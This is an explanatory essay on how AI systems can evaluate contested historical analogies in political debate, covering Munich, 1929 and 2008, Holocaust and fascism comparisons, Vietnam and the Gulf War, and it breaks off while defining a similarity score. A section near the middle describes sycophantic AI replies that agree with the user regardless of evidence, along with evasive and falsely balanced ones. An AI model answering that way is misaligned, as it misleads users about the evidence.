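# How AI Systems Should Evaluate Contested Historical Analogies in Live Political Debate

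## What a historical analogy claims, and three poor ways to answer one

A historical analogy is an argument that compares a past event with a present situation and draws a conclusion about the present from their similarities. Politicians of every kind use them. When President Harry Truman urged Congress in July 1950 to send troops to South Korea, he cited the lesson of the 1930s that giving way to an aggressor brings more aggression and finally war. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, recall that Lyndon Johnson argued against conciliation in Vietnam by citing the Munich Agreement of 1938, under which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Vladimir Putin has used Munich to justify aggression against Ukraine, while opponents of territorial concessions to Russia use it to argue the opposite.

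These comparisons have some effect on the people who hear them. Blair and colleagues ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans and found that when a president invoked a historical analogy, belief that the president had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert assessments, worked about as well. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) found a much smaller effect on what people expected to happen next: an average shift of 0.08 standard deviations across four experiments, and about 0.24 among participants who knew relatively little about the present situation. The people an analogy influences most may therefore have the most reason to ask someone else about it, and they now often ask an AI system.

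Before the system can answer, it has to work out what the speaker is claiming, and a phrase like "this is Munich again" leaves most of the claim unstated. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) points out that anyone who applies the comparison to Ukraine has decided that the shared features settle the matter and that the differences do not count, including the fact that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. The article grants that this view is defensible, but it is much harder to defend than the bare phrase.

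### The form of the argument

Call the past event the source case and the present situation the target case. With letters for their features, the argument runs:

1. The source case had features A, B and C, and outcome D followed.
2. The target case has features A and B.
3. So the target case will probably have outcome D.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives much the same scheme more generally and stresses that true premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Ghilani and colleagues describe the political version as a causal argument: X led to Y, today's situation resembles X, so something like Y will follow. Nobody can observe the predicted outcome yet, so the speaker has to assume that whatever caused Y the first time is at work again.

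Problems with the analogy usually involve feature C. If C caused D and the target lacks C, that difference weakens the conclusion and is called a disanalogy. But C may have had no bearing on D, or we may not yet know whether the target has C, which is common while events are still unfolding. We can't tell which of these is the case by counting shared features.

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might have living creatures because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. These likenesses are real, but it is unclear whether any of them has much to do with producing life. The philosopher Mary Hesse called likenesses between cases "horizontal" relations and connections within one case, such as cause and effect, "vertical" relations. Reid's argument had many horizontal relations but very little vertical connection between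 those features and life. A political analogy can have the same defect and sound far more convincing.

The word "probably" in the third line is also ambiguous. On one reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to John Stuart Mill, each relevant similarity makes the conclusion a little more probable. On another, a decent analogy shows only that the conclusion is worth investigating. Reid claimed only that his idea was "not unreasonable". A commentator who says we have seen all this before may mean that disaster is likely, or only that somebody should check. If a system treats the second meaning as a forecast, it will evaluate a claim the commentator didn't make.

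### 1929 and 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 is a convenient example because it was widely compared to the Great Depression and the outcome is now known. Policymakers and journalists made the comparison after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September. Their argument has the following parts.

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Source case | The Wall Street crash of October 1929 and the depression that followed |
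| Target case | The financial crisis that began in 2007 and came to a head in September 2008 |
| Mapping: which people, causes and events correspond | The share boom of the 1920s to the housing boom of the 2000s; the bank failures of 1930–31 to the fall of Lehman; the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to its later self |
| Lesson: the further claim about the target | A slump on the scale of the 1930s will follow |
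| One disanalogy | The gold standard tied the hands of many central banks in 1929; the major currencies floated in 2008 |

Filling in even the first row takes some care. Bordo and James (2009), in *The Great Depression Analogy*, observe that nearly everyone who drew the comparison cited 1929, although the Depression involved two different problems that called for different remedies. One was the stock market crash, which in their account worsened a recession already under way but did not cause the Depression. The other was a run of banking panics that began in the United States in October 1930 and spread through Central Europe in 1931 after the failure of Creditanstalt, Austria's dominant bank. They argue that Lehman's collapse was "a 1931-like event". Someone who cites 1929 may well have the wrong year for the point they want to make, and correcting it changes the mapping.

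The disanalogy needs the same care. Under the gold standard, a country promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold, so its central bank could not freely cut interest rates or create money. Bordo and James think this left debtor countries with little choice of policy. The United States had more choice, but the Federal Reserve used it badly. It failed to stem four banking panics, and in the autumn of 1931 it raised interest rates sharply to protect the dollar. The gold standard is therefore a large difference between the two crises for Germany, but it explains less about the United States.

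### Four claims in one comparison

A speaker who says that 2008 was 1929 again may be describing, predicting, prescribing or passing moral judgement, and often does all four at once. Blair and colleagues take the first three from earlier work in political psychology and treat ethics as another way analogies persuade. An earlier review by Ghilani, Luminet and colleagues (2017) sorts the effects of analogies slightly differently, into representing a situation, assigning roles to the people in it, making decisions and persuading others. Much of the moral judgement probably comes from the roles, since casting a politician as Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich Agreement, already accuses them of something. Persuasion is an effect on the audience, so someone answering the analogy has nothing extra to check.

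In the 2008 case, the descriptive claim, that the two crises shared important features, held up well. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, found that world industrial output fell at about the same rate in the first twelve months after its peaks in June 1929 and April 2008.

The prediction did not come true. World output began to recover in late spring 2009. In a lecture that the Reserve Bank of India published, Bordo said that American real GDP fell by close to 30 per cent between 1929 and 1933, and by a little over 5 per cent between 2007 and 2009. Unemployment peaked at 25 per cent in the first downturn and a little above 10 per cent in the second.

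However, VoxEU credits the recovery to the unprecedented actions of finance ministries and central banks, and some of the people who took those actions had the 1930s in mind. Eichengreen (2012), in *Economic History and Economic Policy*, asks how far the analogy shaped the response. If it did, people who believed the warning helped prevent the Depression it predicted. The prediction "There will be another Depression" was false, but "There will be another Depression unless governments act on a large scale" may have been right, and the recovery doesn't refute it, because governments did act. An AI system is unfair to the speaker if it marks the prediction wrong without asking which of these the speaker meant.

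The prescription, that the right response to the 1930s was right again, held up better in some parts than in others. Bordo and James find its monetary part fairly clear: a central bank has the tools to revive an economy and should use them. They read the Federal Reserve's large bond purchases from 2009 as a replay of the US Treasury's expansionary gold policy of the 1930s. Speaking at Brookings, a Washington think tank, Eichengreen praised policymakers for avoiding the mistakes that could have produced another Depression, but argued that they could have applied the lessons of the first one better, both before and after the crisis.

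The past gave much less guidance on failing banks. Germany in 1931 merged its two weakest big banks, put public money into all the large ones and later set up what people would now call a bad bank to take over doubtful assets. Governments tried similar things after 2008. But Bordo and James also describe how the earlier rescues fed corruption and public fury, and they see no obvious remedy in either period for the collapse of a very large bank.

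One narrower prescription failed on a technical point, even though the two periods it compared were closely alike. In 1936 and 1937 the Federal Reserve doubled the reserves banks had to hold, and a serious recession followed in which real GDP fell by 5 per cent. After 2008 American banks again held reserves far above the legal minimum, and some commentators feared a second 1937 if the Federal Reserve tightened policy. Bordo and James thought this fear was misplaced because the modern central bank could pay interest on reserves, which let it raise rates without setting off a scramble for cash.

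The remaining question is whether the bankers and the Federal Reserve of 2008 deserve the blame that Franklin Roosevelt's administration placed on their predecessors for the disaster of the early 1930s. Bordo and James argue that the Federal Reserve's fault in the 1930s was largely that it stood by while banks failed, partly because some officials thought the failures healthy. They also criticise it for keeping money too tight through much of 2008, but it did not stand by that time, since it lent on a large scale. Judging the bankers requires a separate inquiry into what they did in each period. Even with those facts, a verdict of blame needs a standard for what powerful people owe the public, and users with different politics will bring different standards.

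### Three poor replies

Suppose a user asks an AI system whether 2008 was a repeat of 1929. There are three easy ways to answer badly (the sample sentences are invented).

The system can endorse the whole comparison as the user stated it, saying, "Yes, 2008 was 1929 all over again, and the same people were to blame." It then accepts a failed prediction and an unexamined accusation along with a sound description. If the user instead asks whether the comparison isn't ridiculous, the system may agree and reject the part that was true. A sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with the user whatever the evidence, easily makes both errors. In describing its rules for model behaviour, OpenAI says it wants its models to default to objectivity and avoid steering users with an agenda. A system that simply adopts the user's agenda also fails to be objective.

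Or it can avoid judging the analogy by saying, "Historians see this in many different ways, and in the end each of us has to decide." That may be true, but the user learns nothing from it about output, unemployment or banks. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and counts them as breaches of honesty. It also lets Claude keep its opinions to itself, so a system could openly decline to say who deserved blame, but it should still give the user the figures on the slump.

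False balance is harder to spot because it looks like fairness. The system presents two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. It might say, "Some economists think the slump after 2008 was as deep as the 1930s and others disagree, so the question remains open." But American output fell by about 5 per cent after 2008 and by nearly 30 per cent in the 1930s, which settles the question. Unlike deflection, this reply tells the user something false about the evidence, and a user who asked in good faith has no easy way of noticing.

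### What a good answer has to contain

A better answer needs calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims prove true. If a system attaches 70 per cent confidence to each of a hundred claims, about seventy should turn out right. One case can rarely show whether a system is calibrated. For example, the recovery did not prove wrong someone who gave a new Depression a 30 per cent chance in January 2009. Judging that person's calibration would require scoring many such estimates. Anthropic asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The first requirement matters as much as the second, because a system can report its confidence sincerely and still be wrong far too often.

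A good answer must also identify the source case, the mapping and the lesson, and check them with the user where the wording is ambiguous, as "1929" is. It then gives separate verdicts on the description, the prediction, the prescription and the moral claim. It names the most important disanalogy and explains how it affects the lesson. Where experts disagree, it reports how they divide, and where the dispute is over values, it identifies the standard the judgement depends on. Finally, it tells the user what would change the verdict. The Strategist suggests that people who use an analogy ask what new evidence would make it implausible, and an AI system can answer that question about its own verdict. For "1929" in early 2009, a reasonable reply would have been a sustained recovery in world output, which arrived within months.

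## Why historians disagree about comparing the present with the past

Historians disagree about whether to compare the present with the past at all, as well as about particular analogies. Some distrust all such comparisons. Others think nobody can understand the past without them. A third group accepts comparison in principle but objects to the dramatic comparisons that dominate public argument. Two recent disputes, one over the Holocaust and one over the word "fascism", brought all three views into the open.

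### The case against analogy

Historians learn to look for what is particular about an event. Peter Gordon, a Harvard historian writing in The New York Review of Books in 2020, explained this habit using the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband's distinction between natural scientists, who look for general rules, and historians, who want to know one thing in all its detail. Anyone who draws an analogy leaves out much of that detail. According to an essay on the History News Network, the American historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. called the result "history by rationalization" because people pick the examples that confirm what they already believed.

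David Hackett Fischer developed the complaint more carefully in *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), a catalogue of historians' mistakes. One mistake is to treat two cases that are alike in some respects as if they were alike in all. When American officials justified the Vietnam War by citing Munich, the historian Arno Mayer replied in 1968 with a list of differences. The Vietcong guerrillas were not like Czechoslovakia's German minority, nor was the Saigon government like the Czech one, and American power in the 1960s was nothing like that of Britain and France in 1938. Mayer then offered his own analogy, to the Greek civil war of the 1940s, with Mao in the role of Stalin and Ho Chi Minh in that of Tito, the Yugoslav leader. Fischer accepted Mayer's objection to the Munich analogy but thought the Greek analogy failed the same test and was worse. Mayer had conceded that there were "specific dissimilarities"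 between Greece and Vietnam but did not specify any.

Fischer also insisted that the similarities in an analogy be relevant to its conclusion, which is where Reid's argument about the planets is weak. A rubber ball may be as red, round and shiny as an apple, but that is no reason to eat the ball. His broadest objection was to using analogies for prediction. He argued that nobody can tell a sound analogy from a false one until the outcome is known, so nobody can assign it a probability beforehand. His example was a book of essays that tried to forecast the effects of the space programme from those of the railways, but was informative mainly about railways.

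Fischer wanted forecasters to extrapolate trends instead, or to use "if this happens, that follows" statements that they had tested on past events. But those methods involve comparison too. Someone who tests such a statement has to decide which past events are similar enough to the present one to count. Fischer's objection is therefore strong against a forecast that rests on one vivid case and much weaker against a forecast based on many. He did not want historians to give up analogies, since he thought creative thinking was inconceivable without them, but he denied that an analogy could ever substitute for proof.

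### The case for it

Gordon's *Why Historical Analogy Matters* describes a case where analogy worked. Archaeologists in the Peruvian Andes could not explain the marks on some old clay pots until they noticed that modern potters use similar marks to tell their pots apart in a shared kiln.

Gordon's main argument is that differences between two events can't show that they are beyond comparison, because a historian needs some common measure to say that they differ. If the past were a separate world, we could know nothing about it, and the promise "Never Again" would be empty because nothing could ever happen again.

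This argument seems right, but hardly anyone seriously holds the view it refutes. It also doesn't explain how to tell a good comparison from a bad one, and Gordon is less convincing on that question. He thinks we can only find out whether an analogy is suitable by making it and seeing whether it illuminates anything, but almost any analogy illuminates something. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller rejects the comparison with fascism partly because today's authoritarian leaders have learned to avoid visible mass violations of human rights. Gordon answers that this confirms the analogy, since leaders can adopt old strategies while disavowing the resemblance. That may be true, but if both open violence and its avoidance support the comparison, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

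### The case against dramatic comparisons

A few months after Gordon's essay, the historian and law professor Samuel Moyn agreed in *The Trouble with Comparisons* (2020) that analogy is central to human reasoning, but objected to how people were using it. He took his model from a quarrel among German historians in the 1980s. Ernst Nolte had argued that Hitler acted in response to Stalin's earlier atrocities, and comparisons of this kind made Nazi Germany look less exceptional. The American historian Charles Maier replied that a genuine comparison shows what is distinctive as well as what is shared. The German post office kept delivering the mail after 1933, like post offices elsewhere, but that similarity is unimportant, and it was the death camps that set the regime apart.

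Moyn thought that Americans who likened Donald Trump to Hitler made the same error as Nolte, collecting likenesses and leaving out differences, though they did so to condemn rather than excuse. He called Trump "quintessentially American", a product of a country with a long record of mass incarceration, inequality and war. In his view, people who saw Trump as the return of a European horror would not ask how their own country had produced him. He predicted that if Trump lost in 2020, they would treat his presidency as an accident and restore the order that came before it.

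However, fascism may also be home-grown. *Making Sense of the Fascism Debate* (Steinmetz-Jenkins, 2024) cites the view of Robert Paxton, a leading historian of fascism, that the Ku Klux Klan was the earliest movement to function like fascism. The cultural historian Sarah Churchwell draws on Black American leaders of the 1930s, including W.E.B. Du Bois, who described the segregated South in fascist terms. *Fascism Today* (Hill, 2020) reports that Churchwell answered Moyn directly, arguing that an American fascism would not look like the Europe of 1933. If Paxton and Churchwell are right, a speaker can use the word "fascism" and still look for American causes. Gordon's simpler reply is that things that have always been bad can still get worse.

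Moyn also thought the comparison had been politically useless, a factual claim for which he offered little evidence. The experiments by Blair and colleagues do not settle it either, because they measured support for a president's chosen strategy rather than success in winning converts or building a coalition.

### The Holocaust museum's statement of 2019

In a June 2019 video, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, called migrant detention centres on the southern US border "concentration camps" and added "Never Again". Liz Cheney, then a Republican congresswoman, accused her of demeaning the memory of six million murdered Jews. A week after the video, the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum announced that it "unequivocally rejects efforts to create analogies between the Holocaust and other events", historical or contemporary. The Forward's *All The Holocaust Denials The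 US Holocaust Memorial Museum Didn't Comment On* traced the announcement to a tweet by a museum historian. In the announcement, which appears in Religion News Service's *Thou shalt not compare historical horrors?* (2019), the museum also distanced itself from a remark attributed to a staff member.

Friedberg, a museum historian, had set out the reasons a year earlier in *Why Holocaust Analogies Are Dangerous* (2018). She took examples from both right and left. Conservative commentators had likened students from Parkland, Florida, who were campaigning for gun control, to the Hitler Youth. A former head of the CIA had criticised border policy with a photograph of the railway tracks at Auschwitz. Friedberg argued that such comparisons demean the dead, shut down discussion and oversimplify a history that people need to study in detail. But she was criticising "careless" and "grossly simplified"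 analogies, a much narrower class than the museum later rejected. She even recommended Weimar Germany, the republic that Hitler destroyed, as an example of what threatens a society when its political centre fails, and readers can only use that example by comparing it with the present.

Nearly 600 scholars eventually signed The New York Review of Books' *An Open Letter to the Director of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum*, which asked for a retraction. They called the museum's position radical and far from mainstream scholarship. They argued that Holocaust education is meant to alert the public to dangerous developments, which it cannot do without pointing to similarities. Two days later, genocide scholars made a more qualified case in their *Open Letter from Scholars of Genocide Studies Concerning USHMM's Position* (2019). They shared the museum's dislike of "facile, mindless and crass" analogies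 but thought others legitimate, particularly in the comparative study of genocide.

On the general question the scholars had the better argument, because learning from the Holocaust means applying its lessons to something else. But the open letter did not defend Ocasio-Cortez's particular comparison, and signing it did not mean agreeing with her. Whether her remark was accurate depends partly on what "concentration camp" means. Gordon notes that people already used the term in South Africa around 1900, and that a concentration camp is not the same as a death camp. In the older sense she was describing a form of mass detention, which could be checked against conditions at the border. Her use of "Never Again" added a comparison with the Nazis and made the claim far larger. An AI system asked about the remark should address both the narrower claim and the larger one.

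The museum had not softened its position much by early 2026. When Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, said children there were hiding from immigration agents and recalled the story of Anne Frank, the museum called the comparison "deeply offensive". A grandchild of Eva Schloss, the Auschwitz survivor whose mother later married Anne Frank's father, defended Walz in The Jerusalem Post. The same article made a point close to Moyn's, that Americans who make Nazi comparisons can overlook their own country's segregation laws and eugenics, on which the Nazis partly drew.

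### The argument over Trump and fascism

Calling a movement fascist makes a historical analogy in a single word. The source case is usually Italy under Mussolini or Germany under Hitler, and the lesson is that democracy will fall unless people act. Speakers have made the charge against very different targets. Steinmetz-Jenkins recalls that Fox News compared Barack Obama with Mussolini in 2009, and that many liberal supporters of the war on terror had earlier come close to George W. Bush's view that democracy faced "Islamofascism".

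Several historians have changed their minds about whether to call Trump a fascist. Ross, in *Lacerations, or Taking the Continuing Fascism Debate with a Grain of Salt* (2026), recounts that Paxton argued against the label in *Harper's* in 2017. After Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Paxton said that the attack had removed his objection. Ross points out that this was a limited change, since Paxton accepted the word as part of the debate but did not say the question was settled.

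During Trump's first term, sceptics of the fascism comparison pointed to large differences. *Intellectual History and the Fascism Debate* (Greenberg, 2022) collects several of them. Victoria de Grazia, a historian of Italian fascism, observed that fascism came out of the trenches of the First World War and always aimed at imperial conquest, while Trump wanted fewer military commitments abroad. Helmut Walser Smith, a historian of Germany, noted that the Nazis quickly crushed Germany's legal and political system, while Trump had left America's standing. Enzo Traverso, in *The New Faces of Fascism* (2019), preferred "post-fascism", a term meant to convey both continuity and change.

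De Grazia's contrast has weakened since then. By January 2026, Ross could list an attack on Venezuela and pressure on Canada and Greenland. But he added that earlier American nationalists had also been expansionist, so nothing on the list is exclusively fascist.

Moyn and the political theorist Corey Robin, two of the most prominent doubters, conceded the point early in the second term. Steigmann-Gall (2025), in *The Wolves Came*, dates both concessions to March 2025 and connects them with deportations without due process and mass dismissals of federal staff. Ross names Stanley Payne, Roger Griffin and Bruce Kuklick among the scholars who still reject the label. In November 2025, Jacobin's *The Trouble With Fascism Analogies* restated the sceptical case. It warned that many observers between the wars failed to see what was new about fascism, and that people who cling to the word today may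 make the same mistake about the present.

Some of the most useful recent contributions come from people who see real parallels but reject the stronger claims. In Gultasli's interview *Professor Hett* (2026), the historian Benjamin Carter Hett compares Trump's attacks on "the swamp" with Nazi attacks on "the system". He thinks a sense of humiliation drove voters in both cases, and that conservative elites in both countries wrongly expected to control the leader they had helped. But Hett finds no ideology in Trump comparable to Hitler's, and he points to courts and grand juries that have rejected prosecutions of Trump's opponents. The scale of violence also differs greatly. The Brownshirts, the Nazi party's militia, had between three and four million members in a country of 66 million, equivalent to 16 to 21 million men in the present American population. Immigration and Customs Enforcement,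 the agency that critics liken to them, has about 22,000 agents, a more than 700-fold difference.

John Ganz, a writer who has long defended the fascism comparison, suggests that people may be using the wrong historical case. In Unpopular Front's *Historical Parallels* (2026), he rejects an attempt to equate the present with Hitler's first year, by the end of which the Nazis had wiped out press freedom, rival parties and organised labour. Mussolini governed more or less within the constitution for his first few years. He imposed a dictatorship only after the murder of a socialist deputy, Giacomo Matteotti, had nearly brought him down. Ganz finds Mussolini's case closer to the present but still quite different. The American equivalent of Matteotti's murder would be the killing of a member of Congress, and the radicals pressing Trump when Ganz wrote were online influencers, whereas those pressing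 Mussolini were militia chiefs who could threaten a coup.

Ganz applies the same scrutiny to Moyn, who had joined the lawyer Jack Goldsmith in comparing Trump with Franklin Roosevelt. Both presidents stretched executive power, but Roosevelt had a large majority in Congress and wide public support, and he built lasting institutions through legislation. Moyn and Goldsmith concede part of this when they describe Trump's support as brittle.

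Greenberg concluded from the essays of Trump's first term that the two camps differed over polemic more than politics. Some thought a frightening historical word would rouse people to act, and others thought it would alienate allies or discourage self-examination. Nearly all the participants condemned Trump and wanted egalitarian reforms. Jason Stanley, a philosopher who used the word freely, called for stronger unions and an end to mass incarceration, while Sheri Berman, a more centrist political scientist, rejected the word. Each camp accused the other of excusing America's own history and warned that the other's language would make people complacent.

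Greenberg was not neutral, as he had co-written a sceptical essay with the historian Daniel Bessner in 2016. Steigmann-Gall, also a partisan, seriously challenges Greenberg's conclusion, arguing that left-wing sceptics avoided the word because it would have obliged them to side with centrist Democrats. He quotes the sociologist Dylan Riley, who wrote in 2015 that the label would lead the left to support whoever won the Democratic primary, and Moyn, who admitted that his reluctance had less to do with accuracy than with "the likely political consequences of certain framings". Moyn's remark fits either account. Greenberg's finding covers a small group of writers who nearly all opposed Trump, and politicians or voters may well use the word for other reasons. An AI system can still learn from it that a historian's rejection of the comparison does not in itself amount to defending Trump.

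### What evidence can settle

Historians who argue about an analogy may disagree about facts, definitions, how much weight a likeness deserves, or what the comparison is for. Evidence helps most with disagreements about facts. Records show how many men belonged to a militia, which newspapers a government closed and whether it obeyed its courts. Hett and Ganz both use such records to correct people who share their politics. Intentions are harder to establish, and forecasts can't be checked until later. In March 2024 Steinmetz-Jenkins mocked historians who had predicted that Republicans would take both houses of Congress in 2022 and use them to undermine democracy. Republicans took only the House. But the predictions he listed also included Trump's return to power, which happened that November, and people are still arguing over the rest of that prediction.

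The records are much less help with definitions. In Eurozine's *On the uses and disadvantages of historical comparisons for life*, Marci Shore, a historian of Eastern Europe, asks how many criteria a movement must meet to count as fascist, six out of twelve or all of them. During Trump's first term, Robin required a consolidated state that had eliminated its opponents by terror, and found that Trump fell short. Stanley's definition is loose enough to include the American South after Reconstruction and India's governing party. An essay in New Politics (2026) proposes lower-case "fascism" for a movement and its aims and upper-case "Fascism" for a finished police state. The essay argues that the first fits Trump but the second does not yet fit the United States. Under those definitions, Robin's old assessment and the charge of fascism can both be true.

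Still, some definitions are worse than others, and testing them on known cases can show which. A definition of fascism that requires a finished dictatorship would exclude Mussolini in 1923 and, as Steigmann-Gall points out, Hitler after his failed putsch that year. A definition that any harsh government meets is too broad to distinguish fascism from other harsh rule. A system can also check whether a speaker would apply the same definition to a leader they like.

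People who agree on the definition may still weigh the similarities differently. Reader Supported News' *Trump and the F-Word* reports Riley's argument that interwar fascism grew out of wars between empires, capitalist crisis and a revolutionary threat from the left. The United States today has no conscription and a weak left, so on this view most of Hett's parallels are superficial. Hett treats humiliation as one of the main causes and finds plenty of it today. Both causal claims can be partly tested by checking whether similar movements in other countries won power where no revolution threatened, and how often humiliated electorates stayed with democracy. The answers could make one argument more plausible than the other, though there were too few fascist regimes to expect a precise result.

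Disagreement about the purpose of a comparison is also partly empirical, because it depends on whether a word draws people to a cause or puts them off. Greenberg found mixed evidence on "fascism". Madeleine Albright's book of warning was a best seller, but Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders both avoided the term in their 2020 campaigns. Evidence could not settle whether rousing people matters more than describing events exactly. Hett admits to feeling this conflict, since he could rally more people by saying that Trump is winning but does not believe it. An AI system is not trying to rally people, so it can acknowledge that a comparison might stir them to a good cause and still tell the user that the claim is wrong. It should not report a historian's objection to a word's effects as a finding that the word is inaccurate.

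## How people and language models misread analogies

Historians can argue over an analogy for years, but officials in a crisis may have only days, and most voters spend a few minutes on it. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people use analogies when they have so little time, and language models make several of the same mistakes.

### Korea and the decision to fight in Vietnam

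In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) argued that leaders use analogies to think, as well as to defend what they have decided. He described six tasks, in which officials use an analogy to work out what kind of situation they face, what is at stake, what they should do, which options will succeed, which are morally right and what dangers each one carries. Most of these tasks match the descriptive, predictive, prescriptive and moral claims in the comparison of 2008 with 1929. The stakes are an addition, and a listener can easily miss that someone who says "this is Munich" is also saying that a world war may follow.

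Khong's main case is Lyndon Johnson's decision in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and then to send large ground forces to the South. Johnson and his advisers often mentioned Munich, but Khong concluded that the Korean War influenced them more. The comparison with Korea made a guerrilla war inside South Vietnam look like an invasion from the North, as in June 1950. It suggested that American troops could save South Vietnam as they had saved South Korea, and that it was right to help a victim of aggression. The comparison also contained a warning, because China had entered the Korean War late in 1950 as American-led forces approached its border.

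That warning helps explain the kind of war Johnson chose. He increased the bombing gradually, although his military chiefs wanted heavier attacks early on. In July 1965 he announced that American forces would rise from 75,000 to 125,000, but he did not call up the reserves.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, attacked the comparison between Vietnam and Korea in a memorandum of October 1964. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable government to defend and a clear cross-border invasion to repel, and that it had none of these in South Vietnam. Ball thought the better precedent was France's war in Indochina, which France lost after its defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered in June 1965 that France had been a colonial power fighting a war its public disliked. Each man had found real differences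 between the American position in Vietnam and the precedent he rejected.

Khong argues that the Korean analogy was persuasive because people tend to take the first past event that comes to mind and to trust obvious similarities. The Korean War was recent, and Korea, like Vietnam, was an Asian country with a communist north and a non-communist south. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, had been in charge of Far Eastern policy at the State Department when the Korean War began.

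Sceptics reply that a president settles on a policy for other reasons and then looks for a past event to justify it publicly. Khong answered that officials used the same analogies in secret memoranda and closed meetings, where they had no public to persuade. He also argued that the wish to contain communism explains why the United States intervened in Vietnam, but not why it chose a gradual, limited intervention over a heavier one. The Korean analogy explains both, since officials learned from it to use enough force to save South Vietnam but not enough to bring in China.

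The first answer is weaker than it looks, because officials also have to persuade one another in private, as Ball and Bundy were trying to do. The second is better, though Johnson could have feared China without thinking about 1950. Whether Johnson made the comparison before or after he decided matters less to someone evaluating the analogy than to a historian of the war, because South Vietnam resembled South Korea to the same degree either way. An AI system should therefore not treat evidence of a speaker's motives as a refutation of what the speaker said.

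### Irrelevant details and selective histories

Government records can't show what Johnson's advisers would have recommended if they had been thinking of a different war. Gilovich tested something close to this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He gave 42 political science undergraduates a description of an invented international crisis and asked how the United States should respond. The strategic facts were the same for everyone, but incidental details recalled the Second World War for some students and Vietnam for others. In the Second World War version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials were briefed in Winston Churchill Hall, while the Vietnam version used small boats and Dean Rusk Hall. Students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention.

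The classroom exercise involved only 42 students and had no consequences for anyone, but Gilovich found the same tendency in people judging what they knew best. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional who played the same position.

In public debate, somebody usually states the analogy outright, and the audience has to work out who corresponds to whom. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, supporters of war called Saddam Hussein another Hitler, and opponents warned of another Vietnam. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that an analogy took the United States to war. On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the fighting began, they asked 122 students in Los Angeles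 to assume that Saddam corresponded to Hitler, whatever they thought of the idea, and to name the Second World War counterparts of Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George Bush.

Forty-one students found no counterpart for Bush, the United States or both, and 15 did not match Iraq with Germany. Spellman and Holyoak could use only 42 answers in their main analysis. Of those students, 21 matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States with the United States of World War II, while 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight matched Bush with the leader of one country and the United States with a different country.

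The country students matched with the United States then affected the rest of their mapping. Of the 16 students who matched the United States with itself and also placed Saudi Arabia, eight matched Saudi Arabia with Britain. Of the seven who had already matched the United States with Britain and also placed Saudi Arabia, none used Britain again, and most chose France.

The comparison of Saddam to Hitler arguably supports different lessons depending on whether Bush is matched with Churchill or Roosevelt. Britain declared war when Germany invaded Poland, before anyone had attacked Britain itself, so matching Bush with Churchill supports fighting for Kuwait. Roosevelt's America supplied arms to the Allies and entered the war only after Japan bombed it, which could as easily support arming Kuwait's neighbours and waiting. A system that evaluates "Saddam is Hitler" without asking which country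 the United States is being compared to may judge a lesson the speaker didn't intend.

Spellman and Holyoak's second experiment is more worrying for anyone who answers questions about history. Between February and March 1991, 76 other students read one of four short histories of the Second World War before doing the same task. All four were accurate but differed in emphasis. One stressed Churchill's leadership and Britain's part in the fighting, and another stressed Roosevelt and American supplies. Among students who gave one of the two consistent answers, readers of the Churchill history chose Churchill and Britain over Roosevelt and the United States by 11 to two, while readers of the Roosevelt history chose Roosevelt and the United States by 11 to one.

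So a few paragraphs of true but selected facts were enough to change what the analogy meant. AI systems often begin an answer with background. If a user asks whether some dictator is another Hitler, the system's summary of the 1930s may determine which past events and people it matches to the present before it evaluates the comparison.

The remaining two histories were written to separate leader from country, for example by praising Churchill while stressing America's national role, but 86 per cent of their readers still kept the two together. People evidently want coherent mappings. But a coherent mapping can rest on a bad assumption, and here the students built theirs around a match between Saddam and Hitler that the instructions had told them to accept.

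Spellman and Holyoak also ran the comparison on a computer program called ACME. It gives each possible match a strength, then repeatedly raises the strength of matches that fit together and lowers the strength of competing ones until the values stop changing. For each of the four histories, the matches that ended up strongest were always among the students' two most common answers. However, the researchers had to write the facts in by hand, 76 statements for the Gulf War and more than 110 for each version of the Second World War, so they had already chosen which facts mattered. A language model has to pick out the relevant facts from an ordinary description.

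### Scoring the similarity of two events

*Past Meets Present* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on finding a past event to match a given one. The main models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Llama 3.1, are now far out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The scoring method is still relevant, because asking a model to rate how similar two events are is an obvious way to automate the evaluation of analogies.

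The test set contained 160 events with no generally agreed analogue. It also contained 20 well-known analogies, such as the one between COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Analogies that people misuse or argue over were left out so that each of the 20 would have a standard answer. This makes sense in a test of whether a model can find the expected match, but it removes most of the comparisons people bring to an AI system during a political argument.

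GPT-4 first summarised each event in four sentences, one each for its topic, background, process and result. Li and colleagues then calculated a similarity score:

MDS = Σ w × A × max(α − L, 0)

MDS stands for multi-dimensional similarity, and the sum runs over the four dimensions. For each dimension, the terms are as follows.

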